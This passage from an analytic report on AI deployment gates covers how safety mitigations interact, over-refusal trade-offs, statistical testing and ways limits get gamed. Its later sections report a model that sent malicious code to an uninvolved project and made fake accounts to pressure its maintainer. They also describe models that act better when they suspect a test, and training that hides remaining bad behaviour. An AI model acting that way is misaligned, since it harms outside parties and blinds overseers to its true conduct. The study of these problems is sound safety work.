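1. Check whether both act at the same stage: on the data before training, during training, or after it. If so, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
2. Check whether the later defence changes the whole model or the whole dataset. If it does, predict a conflict, because it will overwrite the earlier one. If it changes only particular records or outputs, or nothing, predict that the two are compatible.
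3. Check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness in the model, such as a backdoor. If not, predict that they are compatible.
4. Check whether the later defence reduces that weakness, even as a side effect. If so, predict a conflict. Otherwise, predict that they are compatible.

Def\Con was right about seven of eight combinations with known results. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, was 90 percent. A simpler rule, which treats defences as compatible if they act at different stages, scored 40 percent. The researchers had refined the procedure using earlier published work, so the eight cases are not a fully independent test. A better test used 30 combinations that nobody had tried. Def\Con predicted 27 correctly, a balanced accuracy of 81 percent, which rose to 86 percent after the researchers adjusted the settings of one pair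 and its conflict disappeared.

All three of Def\Con's errors were missed conflicts, out of eight conflicts in total. For a deployment gate, missing a conflict is worse than predicting one that doesn't happen. In one of the missed cases, the team trained a model to resist altered images and then pruned it, deleting some of its parameters to remove backdoors. On photographs of faces, accuracy on altered images fell from 37.4 percent with the first defence alone to zero after pruning. The team suspects that the same parameters served both purposes. The steps above would be unlikely to catch this conflict, since they cover overwriting only when both defences act at the same stage, and pruning comes after training.

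The experiments used small image classifiers, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about large language models. The two causes probably apply to those models too. For example, a developer that monitors a model's written reasoning relies on the model to reason openly, so any later training that discourages open reasoning would weaken the monitor.

### Filters and safety training in commercial models

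A misuse filter, or classifier, scores each request or answer by how dangerous it seems and blocks those above a cutoff. Some harmful and harmless requests get similar scores, because a question about how a toxin enters the body could come from a poisoner or a doctor. If the developer lowers the cutoff, the filter blocks more misuse but also more harmless requests. To block more misuse and fewer harmless requests, the developer needs a filter that separates the two better.

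Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" block misuse but also refuse some harmless requests, a trade-off that improved a great deal in a year. An early prototype held up against thousands of hours of attack by human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a revised version cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. In January 2026 the company described a newer design, in which a check that uses very little computation screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding classifier. This design refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and added roughly 1 percent to computation.

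Mitigating one risk does not always reduce the others. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra's new biology safeguards raised correct refusals by 16.7 percentage points and wrongful refusals by about 3.7 points. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how common dangerous requests are. If one biology request in 1,000 is dangerous and real requests resemble the test, then out of a million requests the new safeguards would stop 167 more dangerous ones and turn away about 37,000 more harmless ones. That is about 220 harmless requests turned away for each dangerous one stopped. If one request in ten were dangerous, it would be about two. The same safeguards can therefore be sensible for one group of users and very burdensome for another. They could be justified in both cases if a single dangerous request that got through might start an epidemic.

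Safety training can make the remaining bad behaviour harder to detect. A developer that catches a model lying or cheating can train it on those examples until it appears to stop. The model may have learned not to cheat, or only not to cheat in ways that resemble the examples, and its score improves in both cases. Any bad behaviour that survives will tend to be the kind that the developer's tests miss. The EU code of practice requires developers to report the limitations of their mitigations, and gives the example of training on undesirable behaviour that makes future instances harder to identify.

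This interaction affects both the risk and its measurement, so a mitigation can look better than it is on several criteria at once. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some tests entirely out of training, and by separately measuring the ability to detect bad behaviour, as OpenAI did for Astra.

### Recording the results in an interaction matrix

An interaction matrix has a row for each mitigation and a column for each risk. If x is a package without mitigation k, and x + k is the same package with it, the entry in row k and column j is

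r_j(x + k) − r_j(x).

A negative entry means the mitigation lowers the risk. Meng and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B give a partly filled example. The first row shows the original scores, and the other rows show changes in percentage points.

| Mitigation (target) | Illegal requests | Wrongful refusal | Privacy leakage | Agreement with stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original score) | 37.1% | 39.6% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
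| DPO (harmful answers) | – | – | −4.2 | −45.9 |
| Safe Unlearning (harmful answers) | – | – | +2.6 | −12.8 |
| Unbias (social bias) | −2.2 | +2.8 | +3.0 | – |
| Task Vector (social bias) | −1.1 | +5.4 | +2.5 | – |
| NPO (private data) | +13.1 | −2.3 | – | −17.2 |
| RMU (private data) | −3.1 | +3.2 | – | −10.9 |

A dash means that the risk is in the group the mitigation targets and that the study does not report it as a side effect. A developer would have to fill these cells too, because they include the effect of safety training on wrongful refusals. Every entry in the last column is a synergy, since all four mitigations reduced agreement with stereotypes although none was designed to. Whether any package of mitigations can meet every limit depends on the size of such entries as well as their signs.

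In the four rows that show both illegal requests and wrongful refusals, the two move in opposite directions. The same is true of all 12 models that the team built and defended against bias or privacy risks, as if each defence had made the model more or less inclined to refuse in general. In all nine of the published models with such defences, however, the two moved in the same direction, usually up. One version of Mistral, trained to reduce gender bias, went from 22.6 to 32.5 percent on illegal requests and from 48.0 to 56.5 percent on wrongful refusals. A mitigation like that makes both risks worse, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them.

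Each entry also needs a note of the test it is based on. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a free software library for filling in matrices of this kind. The library covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. Its attacks, defences and measures are interchangeable, so a user can train a model with a defence for one risk and test it against attacks for another. None of the 11 earlier libraries examined in the paper could do this.

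One experiment tested whether differential privacy also protects against backdoors. It used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, with a backdoor planted by adding a meaningless word to some of the 67,349 training records. With 67 poisoned records, the attack worked 98.9 percent of the time on the undefended model and 2.0 percent of the time under strict privacy training. With 673 records it worked about half the time despite the defence, and with 3,367 it worked 98.6 percent of the time. Privacy training limits the influence of any one record, so it helps little against thousands of records that all push the model the same way. A matrix entry of "−97 points" would be correct for the 67-record attack but badly wrong for the 3,367-record attack.

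Some mitigations have almost no effect on other risks. Waheed and colleagues found that removing outliers from the training data made no clear difference to how closely a thief could copy the model. Null results like this are worth recording because developers can use them to decide which tests to run less often.

The entries also depend on which package the developer adds the mitigation to. Suppose that in the invented example, the moves from package A to D and from D to E both tighten the same filter. For each point of misuse avoided, the first move adds about 1 point of wrongful refusals and the second adds more than 6. A developer that measured only the first move and expected a similar ratio from the second would greatly underestimate the increase in wrongful refusals.

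Testing mitigations in pairs helps with this. Write r_j(0) for the risk with no mitigations, r_j(a) and r_j(b) for the risk with one, and r_j(ab) for the risk with both. The quantity

r_j(ab) − r_j(a) − r_j(b) + r_j(0)

is zero if the two effects simply add up. If it is positive, the risk is higher with both mitigations than their separate effects would predict.

Testing mitigations in pairs can still miss effects that appear only when three are combined. Suppose a service has three filters that each attach a warning to suspicious requests, and it blocks any request with three warnings. A hospital's security engineer asks about a flaw in the hospital's own network, and all three filters flag the request. The engineer gets an answer when only one or two filters are on, so tests of each filter alone and of each pair show no increase in wrongful refusals, but the service blocks the request when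 all three are on.

Def\Con handles three or more defences by checking them in pairs, so it could not predict this kind of failure. Tests of Def\Con included some models trained with three defences at once, and the defences worked together. However, these tests covered only combinations that Def\Con had already predicted would be compatible.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten mitigations make 45 pairs, 120 sets of three and 1,024 possible packages. The developer can instead test the complete package, then test it ten more times, leaving out a different mitigation each time. These 11 rounds show what each mitigation contributes when all the others are in place, as they will be for users. They would reveal the problem with the three filters, because removing any one filter would let the engineer's request through. If the developer then changes the package, the entries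 may change too, and it has to test the whole new package before release.

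## When separate limits conflict

With a few entries from an interaction matrix, a developer can estimate whether two limits are compatible before building a package to meet them. Suppose risk 1 is d1 above its limit, risk 2 is d2 above its own, and the developer has one mitigation for each. One unit of effort on the mitigation for risk 1, written x1, cuts risk 1 by one and raises risk 2 by a. One unit of effort on the mitigation for risk 2, x2, cuts risk 2 by one and raises risk 1 by b. To meet both limits, the developer needs

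x1 − b·x2 ≥ d1

x2 − a·x1 ≥ d2.

The lower line requires x2 to be at least d2 + a·x1. Substituting that into the upper line gives

x1·(1 − ab) ≥ d1 + b·d2.

The right-hand side is positive and effort can't be negative, so there is a solution only if ab is less than 1. The least efforts that work are then

x1 = (d1 + b·d2) / (1 − ab)

x2 = (d2 + a·d1) / (1 − ab).

If risk 1 is four points over its limit and risk 2 is two points over, the developer would need 4 units of x1 and 2 of x2 without side effects. With side effects of a = b = 0.5, it needs 6.67 and 5.33, twice as much in total. At a = b = 0.9, it needs about 30.5 and 29.5. At a = b = 1, no amount is enough, because each mitigation adds as much to one risk as it takes from the other.

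The two risks don't need a shared unit. If the developer measures leakage per thousand instead of per hundred, a and b change but their product stays the same. A mitigation with a bad side effect can still be useful if the other mitigation has a small enough side effect. For example, if a = 2 and b = 0.3, the product is 0.6 and the limits are compatible.

When both trade-off rates come from adjusting a single filter, their product is exactly 1. Between packages D and E in the invented example, each point of misuse avoided adds about 6.3 points of wrongful refusals. If the developer tightened a filter to get from D to E, loosening it again would add about 0.16 points of misuse for each point of refusals removed, which is the reciprocal of 6.3. Moving the cutoff back and forth therefore can't reduce both risks. The developer needs another way to reduce refusals that adds less than 0.16 points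 of misuse for each point removed, such as a classifier that is better at distinguishing poisoners from doctors.

### Repairing one risk at a time

Most developers won't solve these equations. They will fix the risk that failed, retest, find that another risk has gone up, and fix that. In the example with a = b = 0.5, the developer repairs risk 1 and then risk 2 in each round, adding just enough effort to bring each risk down to its limit:

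| After round | Total x1 | Total x2 | Risk 1 still over by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 6.625 | 5.3125 | 0.031 |

Each repair to one risk undoes part of the repair to the other, so one full round multiplies the remaining excess by ab, here 0.25. The efforts approach the same minimum efforts as before, 6.67 and 5.33, but never reach them, so in practice the developer has to aim slightly below each limit.

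The loop converges exactly when ab is below 1, which is also the condition for the limits to be compatible. With a = b = 1.2, risk 1 starts 4 points over its limit and is 8.16 points over after one round. A developer who doesn't know a or b can still detect this by comparing successive repairs to the same risk. If, from the second repair onwards, each has to be larger than the last, more rounds will not help. Even when the loop converges, it can be slow. At a = b = 0.9, reducing the remaining excess to a hundredth of its size takes about 22 rounds, each with its own set of tests.

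If separate teams repair the two risks at the same time, each using the last set of test results, the same condition applies, but they need about twice as many rounds. Control engineers face a related problem when they tune parts of a machine separately. *Multivariable Iterative Learning Control Design Procedures* (2018), which uses an industrial printer as its example, shows that independently designed control loops may never settle if they interact strongly. Engineers can make each loop more cautious afterwards, but the resulting design is more cautious than it needs to be.

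Wireless networks run a repair loop of this kind all the time. Each transmitter needs its signal to exceed the interference and noise at its receiver by some target ratio. If it raises its power to get there, it interferes with its neighbours, which raise their power too. Moustakas, Mertikopoulos and Bambos (2012), in *Power Optimization in Random Wireless Networks*, describe how this can set off "a cascade of power increases". They recount a known result that if some set of power levels meets every target, transmitters that each adjust only their own power will converge on it. In a regular grid where all the transmitters have the same target, the power each one needs is proportional to

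1 / (1/γ − 1/γc),

where γ is the target and γc is a critical value set by how strongly the transmitters interfere. A network with a target at nine-tenths of the critical value needs nine times as much power as one at half. Beyond the critical value, no amount of power is enough.

With more than two risks, limits that are compatible in pairs can still be impossible to meet together. Suppose there are three risks, and each unit of effort on one lowers it by 1 but raises each of the others by 0.6. Any two of the limits are compatible, since 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, which is below 1. But the three together are impossible, because each unit of effort adds a total of 1.2 to the other two risks and removes only 1 from its own. The general test uses the whole table of side effects. *Radio resource management for high-speed wireless cellular networks* (2018) sets out the wireless version, in which the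 table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how much the interactions amplify one another, determines whether the targets are feasible. It has to be below 1, and for these three risks it is 1.2.

### What linearity leaves out

The linear model unrealistically implies that if ab is below 1, the developer can meet any pair of limits with enough effort. In practice, side effects tend to grow as the developer pushes a mitigation harder, as they do from package A to D to E, so two limits may be compatible at one level of strictness and incompatible at a slightly higher one. The developer also can't increase effort indefinitely, because a filter that already blocks everything can't be tightened.

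The condition applies only when both risks are over their limits. If risk 2 starts below its limit, the developer may be able to bring risk 1 within its limit without pushing risk 2 over, even with ab above 1. Some mitigations also reduce the other risk, which makes a or b negative. If either is negative, the two mitigations can always meet both limits in this model.

Part of the result holds without linearity. Suppose that more effort on one risk never reduces the effort needed on the other, and the developer can adjust both smoothly. Then, if a workable pair of efforts exists, the repair loop never exceeds it, because the loop starts from zero and each step requires no more effort than the pair already includes. But real mitigations often can't be adjusted smoothly. A developer can't add 0.6 of a training method, and a change that retrains the model may change every risk at once.

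### Criteria that no mitigation can reconcile

Better engineering can lower a and b, but some criteria conflict for purely mathematical reasons. The best-known proof concerns fairness in COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, and both sides' figures were correct.

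Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk.

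Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 400 of them, and because 80 percent of the people it flags reoffend, it also flags 100 people who don't. Its false-positive rate is therefore 100 in 500, or 0.20. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 people who don't reoffend, so its false-positive rate is 0.05. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, equalising the false-positive rates would require changing the predictive value or the miss rate in at least one group.

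Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give probabilities. Their first condition, calibration, requires that in each group, a share z of the people with score z reoffend. The other two require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

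The reason is short. Let u be the average score of a group's non-reoffenders and v that of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)·u + p·v = p.

If u and v are the same in two groups with different base rates, the only solution is u = 0 and v = 1, which is perfect prediction.

The conflict remains even when the limits tolerate small gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. In the data Chouldechova used, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With the predictive value and miss rate from the example, these base rates would force false-positive rates of about 21 and 13 percent. Raising the predictive value to 0.9 would shrink the gap from 8 points to less than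 4. The tool would then pass a gate that tolerated a 5-point gap, though it would never pass one that required equality.

The same identity applies to a misuse filter that serves two groups of customers, if one group sends a larger share of dangerous requests. If the filter has the same miss rate and predictive value for both groups, it must wrongly refuse a larger share of the riskier group's harmless requests.

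These proofs cover requirements that two groups be treated equally, so they don't show that upper limits on misuse, leakage and refusals conflict. The evidence on other safety properties is mostly experimental. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) examines every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty, and gives examples of harmful interactions for each pair. For instance, a model can express its uncertainty by listing several possible answers, but making these lists equally reliable for every group makes them longer on average and so less useful. Cresswell chose the examples to illustrate negative interactions, so they show that conflicts are common but not that they are unavoidable. A developer facing one of these conflicts can reasonably look for a better method, which would be futile for the fairness conditions.

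### Passing several noisy tests

Measurement error compounds when a package has to pass several tests. Take the earlier gate for packages D and E, which runs 1,000 independent trials per criterion and compares the observed rates with the limits. If the three tests are also independent of one another, a normal approximation gives these chances of passing:

| Package | Misuse success | Privacy leakage | Wrongful refusal | All three |
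|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (breaks the misuse limit) | 33% | 99% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| E (meets every limit) | 59% | 57% | 56% | 19% |

The exact binomial figures for D and E are 38 and 24 percent, as given earlier. The approximation is about five points lower because it gives too little weight to results exactly at the limit, which pass.

Each of E's three chances is better than even, but multiplying them gives an overall chance of only about 20 percent. If the three results tended to rise and fall together, E's overall chance could be as high as 56 percent. Real trials are often less independent than assumed in the calculation, since many test requests are variations on one attack. A thousand such requests may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent trials.

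A developer can instead require statistical evidence that each risk is below its limit before deployment. A model passes only if a result at least as good as the observed one would occur at most 5 percent of the time when the true rate is at the limit. For misuse, that means no more than 12 successes in 1,000 attempts.

A gate that requires a release to pass every test can run each test at the 5 percent level, with no adjustment for the number of criteria. Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, using the example of upholstery fabric that had to meet standards for strength, colour-fastness and fire resistance. Statisticians call the method an intersection-union test. A release that breaks a limit can pass the test for that limit only by luck, which happens at most 5 percent of the time, and having to pass other tests as well can only lower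 its chances. The gate as a whole therefore accepts such a release at most 5 percent of the time, however many criteria there are and however their results are correlated. The usual adjustment for multiple testing is needed when one good result is enough. If a drug company could claim success when any one of ten tests came out well, for example, it would have ten chances to be lucky.

A gate that requires a release to pass every test also rejects some good releases. A test's power is the probability that it passes a release that should pass. If three independent tests each have 80 percent power, a good release passes all of them 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's release rule, which blocks a product change unless every "guardrail" measure passes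 a test of this kind. With ten independent guardrails at 80 percent power, a harmless change would pass all of them less than 11 percent of the time.

They propose making each test larger. If the developer accepts a chance β of wrongly blocking a good release and has G criteria, each test should have power 1 − β/G. For three criteria and β = 0.2, each test needs 93.3 percent power, which guarantees a good release at least an 80 percent chance of passing all three, even if the results are correlated.

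For package E, this would take about 190,000 misuse attempts, 280,000 extraction attacks and 470,000 legitimate requests, by a normal approximation. With only 1,000 of each, E would pass less than once in 1,000 tries. A package with a true misuse rate of 1 percent would need only about 1,400 misuse attempts, because the number of trials needed falls roughly with the square of the distance to the limit. A package with a safety margin is therefore safer and also needs far fewer trials.

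The economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich argue in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”* (2022) that requiring every test to pass at the usual level is too strict. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent measures, its chance of passing both tests at the 2.5 percent level is only 0.0625 percent. A regulator could run each test at about the 15.8 percent level and still keep the chance of approving such a drug at 2.5 percent. An effective drug would also be more likely to pass.

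The FDA, the US drug regulator, rejects this in the guidance they were commenting on. One approach in the guidance requires a migraine drug to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. The FDA calls loosening each test to make up for lost power "not acceptable" because it weakens the evidence for each effect, and recommends larger trials instead.

For a deployment gate, the FDA has the better argument. The 15.8 percent calculation assumes that the drug fails on both measures, but Berger showed that the worst case for such a gate is a product that narrowly fails one standard and does very well on the rest. Package D is close to that description, and with looser tests, a package like it could pass nearly 16 percent of the time.

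Berger's guarantee covers one package tested once. It weakens if the developer keeps retesting or tries many packages until one passes.

### When no package passes

If no package passes, the developer should first check whether the test was large enough, since package E fails a 1,000-trial test about four times in five. If the failure is real, the developer can withhold the model, restrict who uses it, develop a better mitigation or revise a limit.

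Withholding the model is the safest choice when the risks can't be undone, as when a company publishes a model's weights and cannot take them back. Withholding also shows that the developer takes its limits seriously. But a withheld model answers no urgent medical requests, while package C refuses only 6 percent of them. People may turn to an older model, or to a competitor's that is less safe. If the limits are incompatible, as the fairness conditions are, the developer could wait forever for a model that meets them all.

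Restricting access lets some people benefit while the developer keeps working. Vetted users probably send fewer dangerous requests, so the developer can loosen a filter for them, as OpenAI does for network defenders. But vetting takes time and favours large institutions, and accounts can be stolen. Limits on rates also don't account for the number of users. If 2.2 percent of misuse attempts succeed, the package fails a 2 percent limit even when only 1,000 people have access, although the expected harm may be far lower than in a general release. The gate therefore needs separate limits for restricted releases, which the developer should write in advance.

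A better mitigation is the most attractive response because it can reduce one risk without accepting more of another. Anthropic's classifiers show how much a year of work can achieve. But nobody can promise that the research will succeed by a given date, and a company under pressure to launch may accept an immature mitigation whose side effects it has not had time to measure. If successive repairs in the repair loop are shrinking, the developer can continue with the mitigations it has, but if they are growing, it needs a different kind.

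Developers are sometimes right to revise a limit. They set many limits before they know what is achievable, and if no package of mitigations passes them all, the limits may have been inconsistent from the start. If a proof shows that the criteria cannot all be met, the developer must relax or drop one to release anything. Forbidding revision can also encourage a company to underestimate risk, because its incentive to do so is probably strongest when an honest estimate would block a release and nobody can change the limit.

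The argument against revising a limit is that it should hold even when it is inconvenient. Who revises it also matters. Koessler and colleagues think governments have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the decision means weighing harm to the public against benefits and costs. A company that raises its own limit makes that decision for everyone else.

Setting two limits, such as an ordinary misuse limit of 2 percent and a firm one of 2.5 percent, would restrict how far a revision could go. The UK's nuclear regulator uses two levels, treating a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI developer could require someone outside the launch team to approve revisions that stay below the firm limit.

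Suppose the developer in the invented example had only packages A to D, and proposed raising the misuse limit from 2.0 to 2.2 so that D could pass. It would have to argue openly that 22 successful misuses in 1,000 attempts are tolerable, given that only D meets all the other limits. It should then test D again on new requests, because it chose the new limit after seeing D's old result. Since D's true rate would equal the new limit, a gate that required evidence at the 5 percent level would still reject it at least 95 percent of the time. To pass reliably, D would need a limit well above 2.2 or a lower misuse rate.

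## How separate limits can be gamed

Package D breaks the misuse limit, but a developer can get it through the gate by testing it more than once. With 1,000 trials per criterion, D passes about 33 percent of the time. It fails all three of three independent attempts with probability 0.67³, or about 0.30, so it passes at least one about 70 percent of the time.

| Attempts allowed | D (breaks the misuse limit) | E (meets every limit) | Release exactly at one limit, stricter gate |
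|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | 55% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 47% | 14% |
| 10 | 98% | 88% | 40% |

The last column shows the gate that requires evidence at the 5 percent level. An unsafe release is less likely to pass this gate, but it still has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Developers retest after a failure but not after a pass, so luck can only help them. If a developer eventually passes and publishes only that result, outsiders don't see the earlier failures. Retesting is tempting because it is sometimes justified. E ought to pass but fails about four times in five, so a team whose good model fails may reasonably suspect bad luck or a broken test.

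Choosing the package after seeing the results has much the same effect. Suppose a developer builds ten variants of D, all with a true misuse rate of 2.2 percent, and tests each on 1,000 new attempts. The lowest measured rate will average about 1.5 percent, which looks like a comfortable pass. This can happen without any intent to game the limit, because developers ordinarily try many packages and the luckiest variant looks like the safest.

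A developer can also tune a package until it sits just inside every limit. Doing better than required earns no credit at the gate, so the developer has a commercial reason to trade any spare safety for a more useful model. E looks like the product of such tuning. It's debatable whether this is gaming, because the developer did say that 2 percent was acceptable. The tuning is harder to defend if it uses the same requests as the gate. A filter adjusted until only 19 of a particular 1,000 attempts succeed will block those attempts more reliably than new ones.

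Sometimes the harm moves to something nobody measures. The refusal criterion in the example covers only urgent medical and defensive-security requests, so a developer could exempt those requests from its filter and let the model refuse chemistry teachers instead. It could also train the model to give vague answers, which are little use to a doctor but don't count as refusals.

The easiest tactic is to choose weak tests. If the original test has 1,000 requests and the developer adds 1,000 crude ones that any model would refuse, D's measured misuse rate halves to 1.1 percent. A developer can also lower its leakage score without changing the model by testing with direct questions instead of an extraction attack, because direct questions can miss leaks that the attack finds.

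### Diesel cars and the laboratory test

In the diesel-emissions scandal, carmakers faced a real trade-off and gamed a limit. A diesel engine burns fuel at high temperature with plenty of spare air, which makes it efficient but also produces nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Engineers can cut nitrogen oxides by feeding some of the exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers the temperature and the amount of oxygen. But this makes more soot and tends to raise fuel use. The soot collects in a filter, and the engine burns extra fuel to clean it. Engineers can also treat the exhaust. A catalyst can trap nitrogen oxides, but clearing it takes regular bursts of fuel. Injecting urea breaks the gases down and usually works better, but the equipment costs more, takes up space and needs refilling.

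Volkswagen wanted to sell clean, economical and affordable diesels in the United States, where the limit on nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, roughly a quarter of what Europe then allowed. In the statement of facts behind its 2017 guilty plea, the company admitted that its engineers had realised they could not design a diesel that met the limit and would also attract enough buyers. In the official test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. The engineers used software that detected the test from signs such as speed, running time, air pressure and steering wheel position. It applied full emissions control in the laboratory and much less on the road.

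The statement of facts also shows that the trade-off was real. When parts of the exhaust system failed in some customers' cars, engineers suspected the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the soot filter. They responded by making the software better at recognising the test.

In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published emissions measurements taken from three diesel cars with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens met the emissions limit in laboratory tests on rollers, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which showed that a diesel could meet it on the road, though doing so involved trade-offs.

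Regulators checked nitrogen oxides mainly in the laboratory, while drivers noticed fuel use every time they filled the tank. Volkswagen shifted the harm to nitrogen oxide emissions on the road, where it was least likely to be noticed.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI model can behave differently in tests without anyone writing software to make it do so. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

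*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's full report, tested whether eight models would do something similar in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model received a hacking challenge with a defined target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 percent of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of runs, and Opus 5.5 in none.

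That would be a remarkable improvement, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to say that they might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model behaves as intended, than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall is due to better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models' reasoning gives this some support. When the newer models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. But a model that suspects a test might reason the same way.

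A little algebra shows why this matters for a gate. Let s be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test. Let q1 be its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and q0 its rate when it doesn't. The test measures

s·q1 + (1 − s)·q0.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 percent of test cases, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 10 percent of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 1 percent, which passes a 2 percent limit. If the model almost never suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there is close to 10 percent. The measured rate falls if the model misbehaves less when it doesn't suspect a test, which makes it safer, but it also falls if the model suspects tests more often, which doesn't.

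A misbehaviour score of zero is weaker evidence if the model often suspected it was being tested. AISI did 300 runs of Opus 5.5 in these scenarios. If those runs were independent, no failures in 300 would give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the model suspected a test in 270 of them. Only 30 runs would then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition would be about 10 percent. The strength of a pass on misbehaviour as evidence therefore depends on test awareness, whether or not the gate includes awareness as a criterion.

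This can happen without the model deceiving anyone. Safety training often uses artificial scenarios, and a model may have learned to be careful in situations that resemble them. The cause is also hard to establish. Some researchers alter the internal activity that seems to represent a model's awareness of being tested, then check whether the model refuses more. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the alteration may affect refusal directly, in which case awareness would not explain the change in refusals.

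A developer can't fix this just by adding a limit on evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of studying it in open models and found that the measures barely correlated. So a model could score low on one measure and still recognise tests in another way.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. It might have been more careful if real people had been involved. Its actions still broke its instructions, so the result counts against it, but 32 percent is a poor estimate of how often it would attack in deployment.

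### Perplexity as a single limit

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue about whether a single measure could be used to set the pace for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare developers' progress and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

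If a model assigns probability p_i to the i-th of N pieces of text, given everything before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i).

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity measures capability, and lower values generally go with greater ability. It does not directly measure safety, since two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how often they leak data or help with crimes. A cap on perplexity would work like a capability threshold.

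The measure does capture something important. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's results on a fixed set of the company's own code. In those results, the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity does not reflect all of a model's training. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but before the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, but capability scores of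 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 even predicts text better than o3 but scores lower, at 137, according to figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article.

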